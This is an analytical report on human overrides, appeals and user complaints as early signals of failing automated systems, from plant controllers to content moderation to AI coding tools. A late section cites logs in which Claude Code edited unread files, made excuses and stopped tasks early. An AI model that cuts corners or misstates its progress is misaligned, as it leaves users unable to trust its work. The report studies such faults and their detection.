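The 65% is probably the sum of the first two rows. If so, it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shook gives no source or sample for the breakdown. He also writes that applications "fail", which could include controllers that stay on but do no good, and a quarter of them fail within months, not in the second or third year. His percentages are shares of all applications, not just unmaintained ones. The ARC report could contain independent evidence, but Mayo and his co-authors don't describe its data, and readers can't check a private communication.

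The figure also fits poorly with the uptime surveys. If 65% of all controllers were off, average uptime could be at most 35%. The surveys may have covered well-maintained plants or left out abandoned controllers.

*APC maintenance scheduling*, which Mayo and his co-authors published in Hydrocarbon Processing a few months earlier, makes a more cautious claim. It cites reports that after 18 to 24 months, more than half of installations have been removed or provide no benefit. Many controllers probably fall out of use within a few years, but the 65% figure is best treated as a rough industry estimate.

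### The ethylene plant controller

Explaining a low service factor can take a lot of investigation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Ethylene plant uses best practices to improve controller performance* (2006) describes an MPC controller for separating hydrocarbons at a Nova Chemicals site in Alberta, Canada. In one month, the controller ran all day on only two days and for about a third of the day on five others, probably during the day shift, when engineers were present. If it was off the rest of the month, its service factor was about 12%.

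The article leaves unclear whether operators switched automatic control off whenever the engineers went home, or the engineers switched it on only to work on it.

Monitoring software also calculated two indices. The relative performance index compares a controller's speed with its original design and should be close to 1, but it averaged 0.5. The model index measures the accuracy of the controller's predictions. It averaged 0.59, where values near 1 are good and values below 0.5 indicate significant problems.

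The main problem turned out to be in the PID controllers underneath the model. A stale model had looked like a natural explanation, and some predictions were poor, but most were excellent. One of the controllers regulated the flow into the main column and took 7 minutes to recover from a disturbance instead of the intended 1.5, largely because its valve was sticking. The article recommends adding a positioner, a device that helps a valve move to the position the controller sets. The low service factor coincided with a real fault, but rebuilding the whole model would have left most of it unfixed.

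### Why switching off is ambiguous

Operators often take over because a valve sticks or a sensor is faulty, and engineers can often identify these problems with simple checks. If a measurement keeps swinging, the CEP article suggests putting the loop in manual and holding the valve still. If the measurement then settles, the valve may be the cause. If a reading is stuck at the end of its scale, the sensor may be faulty.

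Operators also switch controllers off for reasons unrelated to the equipment. In *Switching off*, Boder draws on 39 years in industry to describe operators who had missed the training and came on shift never having seen the controller. He thinks it reasonable for them to switch it off. He has also seen operators switch controllers off because they preferred to run the plant themselves.

Operators can reject a controller because they mistake its correct behavior for a fault. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper machine on which MPC regulates moisture at two points by changing the steam pressure in two dryer sections. When one steam pressure reached its limit, the controller let the first moisture reading fall below its target to bring the second closer to its own. An operator accustomed to separate control loops could easily think the controller had overreacted. Forbes and colleagues warn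 that operators may switch off a controller they don't understand and leave it off for the rest of the shift. *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025), a review of computer models of drug production, describes the same problem.

A single night's change can also lead an operator to switch off automatic control. In a scenario described by Desborough and Miller, a night operator retunes a controller for maximum production in cool weather. Nobody tells the day operator, who is trying to save energy. When the controller sets off repeated alarms, the day operator puts it in manual. The log shows an operator rejecting automatic control, but the cause was another operator's adjustment. If the episode leaves operators wary, they may keep the controller off after engineers have fixed it, since trust recovered only gradually in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

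In 1998, Honeywell interviewed more than twenty managers, engineers and technicians at eight sites. The interviews suggested that operators were control engineers' most important source of information, and that MPC problems usually came from difficulties in operating the plant rather than from bad models or tuning. Operators' reactions therefore seem to be a good way to detect a problem, but they are poor evidence of whether the model caused it.

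### Hidden distrust

An operator can also leave a controller on but tighten its limits so much that it can barely act. Suppose engineers allow an MPC controller to set a flow anywhere between 80 and 120 tonnes an hour, and an operator who dislikes its moves changes the limits to 99 and 101. The service factor is still 100%, but the controller can use only 5% of its original range.

In an extreme case, an oil refinery called Boder in to examine an optimiser, a program that coordinated several controllers, after operators had left it off for a long time. They had gradually tightened the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until there was almost nothing left to optimise. If most of the tightening happened before they switched the optimiser off, a record of limit changes would have given an earlier warning than the service factor. Boder calls tightened limits the most common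 problem he has seen with this type of controller.

Desborough and Miller estimated that as many as 30% of MPC controllers were inoperative and that operators had disabled a similar number by tightening the controllers' limits. If they were right, checking only for controllers that were off would have missed about half of those not in effective use. Many of the missed controllers could have been counted as running in the average uptimes of 86% and 77%.

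In *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), Rohit Patwardhan and Blaine McIntyre of Matrikon propose a measure called effective utilization, which accounts for how much freedom a controller has left. It can reveal tightened limits but not why they were tightened. They say the reason may be poor performance or poor training.

A few plants prevent hidden distrust by locking the limits, so that operators who dislike a controller have to switch it off. Boder sees an advantage in this, because engineers then have to deal with the problem. But locking the limits also prevents good operators from making useful adjustments.

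### Operators or performance indices

Neither the surveys nor the Nova case compares the date when operators lost confidence in a controller with the date when a performance index first fell, so they can't show which gives the earlier warning.

In practice, operators may often give the first warning because engineers check their behaviour more often than they check the models. Forbes and colleagues describe a typical schedule in which site staff check service factors every day or week and specialists check the models every month or quarter. Shook writes that service factor and operator feedback are the most common grounds for deciding whether a controller needs maintenance. Operators would lose this advantage if software calculated an index every day, as it did at Nova.

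Operators also put up with many faults. In the Honeywell survey, an algorithm assessed the controllers that were not in open loop and rated 32% of the whole sample excellent or acceptable and another 32% fair or poor. About half of the controllers that operators had left running were therefore performing badly. Either the operators hadn't noticed or they didn't think the problem was serious enough to switch the controller off.

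Indices have their own weaknesses. One common index compares how much a temperature or other reading varies now with how much it varied in an earlier period. Patwardhan and McIntyre point out that this index can rise because the plant has become less stable, even if the controller works as well as before. An index of controller performance also needs data from when the controller is running, so operators who switch it off limit what the index can detect. At Nova, the software could rate the controller only on the few days when it was on.

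### When an override adds information

An operator's decision to take over is hard to judge from a plant's log, because nobody sees what the controller would have done next. A planner's changes to a sales forecast are easier to judge, because companies can keep both the software's forecast and the adjusted version, then check which was closer to actual sales.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied planners' adjustments using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, apparently because planners were too optimistic.

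Planners also adjusted many forecasts. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper from the same project, found that three manufacturers had changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The fourth company, a retailer, had changed 14% in one group of products and 8% in another. The paper cites laboratory evidence that people adjust forecasts because they see patterns in random variation. In one experiment, people kept adjusting even though a display showed that it was costing them money.

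Large adjustments probably did better partly because planners made them when they knew something specific, such as that a big customer was about to leave. The size of an override is therefore a useful clue to whether it contains information, though not necessarily about a fault. The software may have extrapolated past sales well but had no data on the customer's plans.

*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, suggests that some overrides are predictable. It reports an experiment in Alibaba warehouses, where an algorithm tells workers which box to use for each order. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Sometimes they knew of a better solution, and sometimes the instructions were too difficult or tedious to follow exactly.

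The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, this reduced the share that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time for the targeted packages by 4.5%. A deployer could also use the predictions to look for faults. If overrides rise because the warehouse has received more awkward orders, the model should predict much of the rise, and only the part it doesn't predict would be a reason to suspect the algorithm.

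### Machine learning controllers

We still have little field evidence about how operators react to newer machine learning controllers. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on people in automated factories, finds that theory about keeping humans involved has developed much further than testing in real plants.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a field result from a system that controls production lines at car-parts plants. The researchers work for Liveline Technologies, the company behind the system. The system learns a simulation of the process from plant data, then trains several control policies in the simulation by trial and error. It scores each policy, and half of the weight in the score is a penalty for settings that differ from the ones operators normally use.

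The researchers removed this penalty for six months at one plant. Operators then overrode 23% of the policies, even though every policy had met the company's thresholds for accuracy and process stability. Gu and colleagues conclude that the score needs to account for operators' trust separately. But they don't report whether the rejected policies were sound and merely unfamiliar, or had faults that the tests missed. The sample was only 15 policies, and 23% of 15 isn't a whole number, so it is unclear what the percentage measures.

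The penalty could also make overrides less useful as a warning. If the system selects policies that resemble operators' habits, operators will probably override fewer of those policies, whether or not the policies work better. The system checks weekly for worsening performance and changes in sensor data, and it also retrains after equipment changes or when it has enough new data. Gu and colleagues don't list overrides among the triggers for retraining.

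## Appeals, reversals and moderators' disagreement in content moderation

On most large social media platforms, people whose posts are removed by a model can appeal, but they can't switch the model off, as a plant operator can with a controller that seems to be failing. They may notice the model's mistakes before anyone at the platform does. The frontline users in the strict sense are the moderators who review posts for a living, because they work with the model.

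### The path of a post

When someone publishes a post, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) scores how likely the post is to break the platform's rules. Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.95, sends those between 0.6 and 0.95 to a queue for moderators, and leaves the rest up. If it removes a post, it notifies the author, who can appeal. A moderator or another model then reviews the decision and either restores the post or confirms the removal.

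A moderator who approves a post that the classifier scored at 0.9 disagrees with the classifier. Authors can dispute a removal by appealing, and users can point to a possible missed violation by reporting a post that stayed up. Moderators in this example never see the posts that the classifier removes by itself, so only the authors can object to wrong removals among the posts it scored highest.

Fully automated decisions can make up most of a platform's moderation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to file a record of each moderation decision. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* that TikTok had marked 91% of its records for the second half of 2025 as fully automated.

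### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 30% of the wrongful removals, or 300, and 3% of the other 9,000, or 270. The platform receives 570 appeals, and about 53% of them deserve to succeed, although only 10% of the removals were wrong. The overturn rate is much higher than the error rate because users with a good case are more likely to appeal.

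The next table shows the effect of doubling the model's errors and, separately, of replacing a long appeal form with a single button. With the button, 60% of authors whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, as do 20% of those whose posts were rightly removed. These examples assume that every appeal is decided correctly.

| | Wrong removals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
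| Starting point | 1,000 | 570 | 300 | 53% |
| Model makes twice as many errors | 2,000 | 840 | 600 | 71% |
| Appealing becomes easier | 1,000 | 2,400 | 600 | 25% |

Reversals double in both cases, so an analyst who tracked only reversals might mistake the effect of a new appeal button for a sign that the model is failing. The button lowers the overturn rate in this example, so someone who tracked only that rate might think the model had improved. But easier appeals could raise the rate if the old form had mostly discouraged people with a good case.

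Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, suggest in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* using reversals to calculate a minimum error rate. If each reversal corrects a wrongful removal, 300 reversals among 10,000 removals show that at least 3% of the removals were wrong. This minimum holds whoever appeals, though it will be far below the true error rate if few people do.

A platform can compare this minimum with a target it has set in advance. It has missed the target if

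(1 − *ε*)*R* / *D* > *b*

where *D* is the number of removals, *R* is the number of those removals it reversed, *ε* is the share of reversals that didn't correct a mistake, and *b* is the highest error rate the target allows. Some reversals don't correct a mistake because the author supplied new evidence or the platform restored the post as a goodwill gesture.

The platform can tell that a model has exceeded its target error rate before all the appeals arrive. Agarwal et al. give the example of a million removals with a target of 3%, or 30,000 errors. If the platform will eventually reverse 47,000 removals, it will pass that limit once about 64% of the appeals are in. If it will reverse 150,000, it will pass the limit at 20%, so the warning comes earlier when the model is worse. With 47,000 reversals, the conclusion that the model missed its target would be wrong only if more than 36% of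 the reversals hadn't corrected a mistake.

The method is theoretical, and its inventors haven't tested it on a platform's records. It also can't show that a model is working well, because few reversals may only mean that few people appealed. A platform could avoid setting off the alarm by rejecting valid appeals. If it counts reversals of last month's removals against this month's total, it may get a false alarm.

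### YouTube's shift to automatic removal in 2020

In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic sent many of YouTube's reviewers home, and the company relied more on software to remove videos. This created an unplanned test of whether appeals respond to a less accurate system. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and chose the latter. It accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas tripled, as The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) reports.

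The removal totals below come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. The appeal totals come from TheWrap, which also reports that reinstatements roughly quadrupled.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | About 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals per 100 removals | 2.7 | 2.9 |
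| Overturn rate | About 25% | About 50% |

Appeals and removals both nearly doubled, so the share of removals that people appealed hardly changed. The overturn rate was much more informative. Reinstatements also rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%, so the minimum error rate doubled.

YouTube had assigned extra staff to appeals, and more careful reviews may have contributed to the increase in reversals. The company had told creators in March to expect more removals, so it didn't need users to warn it. The case suggests that appeals data change when a system becomes less accurate, but quarterly totals can't show how quickly.

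### Wrongful bans at Meta in 2025

Meta's users complained of mistakes while the company's published figures were improving. On 29 May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States since January.

By 24 June, administrators of Facebook Groups had joined the people complaining about a wave of bans on Facebook and Instagram. *Facebook Group admins complain of mass bans* (Perez, 2025) reports that, according to users, the suspensions had affected thousands of groups. Meta confirmed that a "technical error" had affected some groups and said it was fixing the problem, and later told Social Media Today that it had fixed it.

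BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that Meta had seen no evidence of a significant increase in incorrect enforcement. About a week later, people were contacting the BBC about bans on their personal accounts, according to its article *'There is a problem'*.

Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?* quotes an August BBC report that tens of thousands of people had been complaining about account bans for months and that more than 500 had contacted the BBC. Meta often lifted a ban after the BBC asked about it. On 27 August, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%.

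Both the complaints and the figures could be accurate. The figures covered only the United States, while the complaints came from around the world. The figures may also have left out most account bans. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), which later explained how the company counts its mistakes, defines a mistake as a wrongly removed item of content. By that definition, a platform's count of mistakes could fall while it wrongly banned more people.

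A platform can also make fewer mistakes by enforcing its rules less. If it removes half as many posts and is still wrong about 10% of them, it makes half as many mistakes even though its model is no more accurate. Social Media Today made this criticism of Meta's figures and pointed to a steep fall in action against bullying and harassment.

Users' complaints were an early public sign of the error with Facebook Groups, but Meta's own monitoring may have detected it first. The evidence of a wider problem with account bans is weaker. The reversals show that some bans were wrong, but people who contact a journalist probably have stronger cases than most banned users. A platform as large as Facebook will also always have many wrongly banned users. To show that the problem had grown, an analyst would need weekly counts of bans and reversals from before and during the wave.

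On 11 December 2025, Meta published its first worldwide estimates of precision, the share of removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a "very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. This disclosure came in March 2026, at least eleven weeks after that quarter ended. Users may have noticed wrongful removals at the time, but they could not have known that the total had more than doubled. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

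### When a model decides the appeal

Complaints about wrongful bans continued in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people often have to appeal to another AI system. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The New York Times, describes what happened to Camille Hanson, an English teacher with almost a million followers. In March, Meta told her that it would delete her accounts for fraud. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't ask for another review.

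A Meta spokesman said the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and found 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. But even if the new tools make fewer mistakes, appeals can become less useful as a warning. If the model that decides appeals has the same weakness as the one that removes posts, it will reject the appeals that would have revealed the weakness. The overturn rate will fall, and the platform may take this as a sign of improvement.

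People who can't get a fair second decision may turn to the press, where being well known helps. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, describes how Meta that autumn restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a candidate for the US Senate. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. If a fault affects only unknown users, the people who can fix it may take much longer to hear about it.

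### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

Article 20 of the DSA gives people in the EU the right to challenge a platform's decision through an internal complaint. They challenged 165 million decisions between the law taking effect and February 2026, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

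Large platforms also have to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, including precision and recall (the share of all violating posts that the system catches). The table below compares these two measures with the share of complaints that led to a full or partial reversal in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues collected the precision and recall figures, and Maynard compiled the complaint data from the platforms' official reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

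| | Declared precision | Declared recall | Complaints reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 94.0% | 95.0% | 11.8% |
| YouTube (excluding ads for precision and recall) | 86.4% | 0.15% | 9.6% |

TikTok has the highest overturn rate of the three platforms but also reports the highest precision, which suggests that overturn rates do not measure error. The complaint data cover more kinds of decision than the precision figures, and the platforms may define a complaint differently. YouTube also seems to receive many complaints that it considers baseless. Maynard counts about 1.5 million suspensions at YouTube for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, over 90% of the total for all large platforms.

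TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions and reported taking about 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative. Dividing the reversals by the actions gives a minimum error rate of about 2.8%, slightly higher than the 2.4% of automated removals that were wrong according to its declared precision. The difference doesn't prove the declared figure wrong, because some of the complaints may concern earlier actions or ones that other users requested, but it is a good reason to check whether the two figures describe the same decisions.

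The declared figures are also hard to interpret. Facebook reports 100% accuracy but only 52% recall. This is possible, after rounding, because most posts break no rules. If 1,000 posts in a million are violations and the system misses 480 of them, it is still right about more than 99.9% of posts. YouTube's recall of 0.15% is so low that the company may be using an unusual definition.

Agarwal and his co-authors point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform could calculate it as the share of decisions that nobody successfully appealed, in which case complaints could never contradict it. The law also doesn't require platforms to set a target in advance, so outsiders have nothing to compare the minimum error rate with.

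A platform may receive few complaints because complaining is difficult. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) described a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had failed to give users simple ways to report illegal content or effective ways to challenge moderation decisions.

### Out-of-court disputes

People in the EU can also take a dispute with a platform to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, only about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

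That percentage probably exaggerates how often the platforms were wrong. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions by one of these bodies between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform had failed to supply the content in question, so the centre decided for the user by default. The results were closer when it could examine the content:

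| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These rates apply only to people persistent enough to take their case to an outside body. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could review hardly any of them, so it provides little evidence about the kind of mistake that Meta's users complained of in 2025. It took 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is too slow to give much warning of a sudden fault. It is mainly useful as an independent check on a platform's second decisions.

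### Moderators who disagree with the model

Moderators can signal a fault much sooner, because they may disagree with the classifier within minutes of a post entering the queue. If the platform stores the classifier's score with the moderator's decision, it can calculate a daily override rate. But moderators' willingness to disagree may depend on how the platform judges their work. A moderator who corrects the classifier gets credit if auditors score decisions against the written policy. If auditors instead score moderators by how often they agree with the classifier, the same correction counts as a mistake, and moderators will learn to accept the classifier's errors.

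Platforms also use human reviewers to measure precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of removed content as violating or not. Two people may review the same item, with a third breaking any tie. Their disagreements are useful information too. If reviewers used to disagree about 5% of removals and now disagree about 15%, a new slang term may have confused both them and the classifier, or a rule may have become unclear. If the tie-breakers still uphold the usual share of removals, measured precision will stay the same, and only a record of the disagreements will show the change.

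A metric can also move because reviewers label content differently, even when the platform hasn't changed. Meta attributed much of an apparent rise in nudity, graphic violence and bullying in the third quarter of 2025 to better training and review procedures, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The company has since begun to use AI to help measure how much violating content people see. If that AI tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that removes posts, the measurements may miss the same violations.

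Moderators increasingly have to judge systems that may replace them. In July 2025, TikTok moderators in Berlin, supported by the union ver.di, went on strike over a plan to replace their team with AI and outside contractors. The next month, Britain's Communication Workers Union criticised TikTok's plans to cut moderation jobs in London and called the AI alternatives immature. In 2026, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some whose work it was handing to AI.

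Moderators know about new insults, local politics and the ways people disguise banned phrases, which a test set may leave out. They also have a strong reason to remember the AI's failures and overlook its successes. Companies have the opposite incentive. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that the company's AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Even if those figures are right, moderators may catch errors that the AI makes repeatedly.

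A platform could test the moderators' claims by giving outside experts a sample of posts on which moderators and the classifier disagreed, without revealing who made which decision. If the experts side with the moderators 70% of the time, the disagreements contain useful information, even if the moderators are worried about their jobs. Disagreements recorded before the company announced layoffs would be especially valuable, because moderators had less reason to exaggerate.

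### Missed violations and coordinated reports

Appeals rarely reveal the violations a classifier misses, because authors have no reason to complain when a platform leaves their posts up. If a classifier stops recognising one kind of hate speech, removals and appeals will both fall. A platform that tracked only appeals might conclude that the classifier had improved.

Reports from other users can reveal some of these misses. Agarwal and his co-authors use them to calculate an upper limit on recall. Suppose a platform correctly removes 9,000 posts and then confirms, after user reports, that it missed another 1,000. It has caught at most 90% of the violations, and probably fewer, since users won't have reported every post it missed. Reports are least likely where everyone who sees a post agrees with it, as in a private group of extremists.

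Organised groups can find faults that individual users don't report. The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech, mostly in Slovak, that platforms had left up. In 84% of the cases it could review, the centre decided that the posts broke the platform's rules. This suggests a weakness in moderating Slovak, which an average across all languages could easily hide.

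Organised groups affect which faults appear in the data. Hate speech accounted for about two-thirds of the centre's reviewed decisions on content that platforms had left up, and the centre decided against the platforms in 70% of those cases. For misinformation, the figure was 31%. If campaigners had concentrated on misinformation, the overall rate of 63% would probably have been much lower, even if the platforms had moderated in the same way.

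A hostile group can use reports and appeals to mislead a platform. Its members might report an opponent's harmless posts hundreds of times, or appeal every correct removal of their own posts to overwhelm the reviewers. A platform that counts each report or appeal as independent evidence could mistake either campaign for a fault in its model, so it should discount those that come from one source.

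Platforms seem to penalise abuse of appeals much more often than abuse of reports. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, but only 438 for unfounded reports. False reports may be rarer, or platforms may find it harder to prove that somebody made one in bad faith. So many suspensions for complaints could discourage valid appeals, which would hide some of the model's mistakes.

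## User complaints and internal evaluations of language model products

Companies that sell language model products test them before each release and also receive complaints from many users, so it is sometimes possible to compare the two. The frontline users here are mostly programmers who work with an AI coding tool all day, and the deployer is usually the company that built the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published accounts of three cases in which a fault reached users despite their tests.

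| Case | Faults began | First complaints or doubts | Company confirmation | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models, 2025 | 5, 25 and 26 August | Early August | Late August (in part), 9 September | 2 to 16 September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April | Early March | 23 April | 7, 10 and 20 April |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | Before launch, from testers | Week of 28 April | 27 to 29 April |

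### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs in the systems that run Claude, not in the models. The first began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long conversations, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

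The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes made a model discard the most likely next word. Both began on 25 or 26 August.

Users started to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. It soon confirmed part of the problem, a 56.5-hour decline in the quality of its Opus 4.1 model, which Willison (2025) noted in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. On 9 September, Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) disclosed a routing error that had begun five weeks earlier.

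The early complaints may have had little to do with the routing error, which affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests at the time. Some people complain about a language model in any given week. The spike in complaints on 29 August is better evidence, because the error began affecting more requests that day. Anthropic's engineers knew about the spike but didn't immediately connect it to a change they considered routine.

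### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

An invented example shows how hard the routing error was to measure. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% of a 1,000-question test right, but only 60% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.16 points, while chance can move it by about 2.5 points either way. Even at the peak of 16%, the score would fall by only 3.2 points, and only if the test ran during that hour.

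The average also hid that the errors were concentrated among some users, as an average can when a model fails one group of patients. If the wrong server answered a request, it was likely to answer the follow-up questions too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

Anthropic gives several other reasons why its evaluations didn't capture the problems users described. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still complete a test task. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms. The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, which would give it a better chance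 of catching a routing error.

Privacy rules that protect users also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when Anthropic's engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so an engineer who saw a complaint on a public forum often couldn't examine the exchange behind it. A complaint is therefore much more useful if the user attaches the conversation, for example with a feedback command.

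User reports also helped after the engineers had found a cause. On 4 September, Anthropic removed the third bug from Haiku 3.5, where it had first seen the problem. It then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug, and reversed the change in that model on 12 September.

### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that uses a Claude model to read, write and run code on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints of spring 2026 to three changes in the software around the model:

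- **Lower default effort (4 March to 7 April).** Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that Claude did before it answered.
- **Lost reasoning history (26 March to 10 April).** After a session had been idle for an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices.
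- **A length limit (16 to 20 April).** A new line in the system prompt told Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, at most 100 words in its final reply.

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change made the program slightly less intelligent but much shortened the wait for a response. The company considered this a worthwhile trade-off because users had complained that the program seemed to freeze. Other users then complained that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default. These later complaints corrected the company's judgement about what users wanted, a question that a test score could not have settled.

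The second fault went undetected in code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic staff. Many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and an experiment that ran only on internal servers made the fault harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the fault in most sessions, even when engineers tested public versions. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

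Several weeks of testing showed no decline from the third change. Users' complaints then prompted an investigation in which engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the new line. A programmer would struggle to notice a 3% drop, so many of the complaints after 16 April may have been about the earlier faults.

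The faults overlapped in time but affected different people. A programmer who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle might have noticed nothing until mid-April, while one who used the default effort and left sessions idle during long breaks would have had two problems at once from 26 March. The three separate changes therefore looked to Anthropic like "broad, inconsistent degradation."

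Complaints also continued after repairs. Nolan (2026) reported user complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, after Anthropic had fixed the first two faults and before it introduced the third. Some users may still have been running an old version, and others were describing their experience over the previous few weeks. Trust may have taken time to recover, as it did in Lee and Moray's simulated plant.

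Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company did not publish its full explanation until 23 April. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

Outside measurements differ on how large the decline was. Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. But another security company, Veracode, found that the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two companies measured different things, and a test of security flaws may not detect that Claude forgets its plan halfway through a long session.

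### An analysis of 6,852 session files

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a public report that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from a programmer's logs, is the fullest version of the analysis. It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) between 30 January and 1 April.

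| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The interruptions are a kind of override, since the user stops Claude mid-task. The other two rows help explain the interruptions, as they show that Claude was editing more files without looking at them first. This evidence is much more useful to an engineer than a complaint that Claude feels worse, because it includes dates and a specific change in behaviour.

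The logs don't isolate a fault, though. In early March, the programmer went from at most three sessions at a time to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects, and Claude Code had received a new model, Opus 4.6, in February. Another measure, a script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early, went off 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the programmer wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero means little.

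The analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Anthropic introduced the change gradually in early March, and the programmer noticed the decline on 8 March, when the change affected more than half of the reasoning in the logs. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that the change affected only the display and that Claude was still reasoning.

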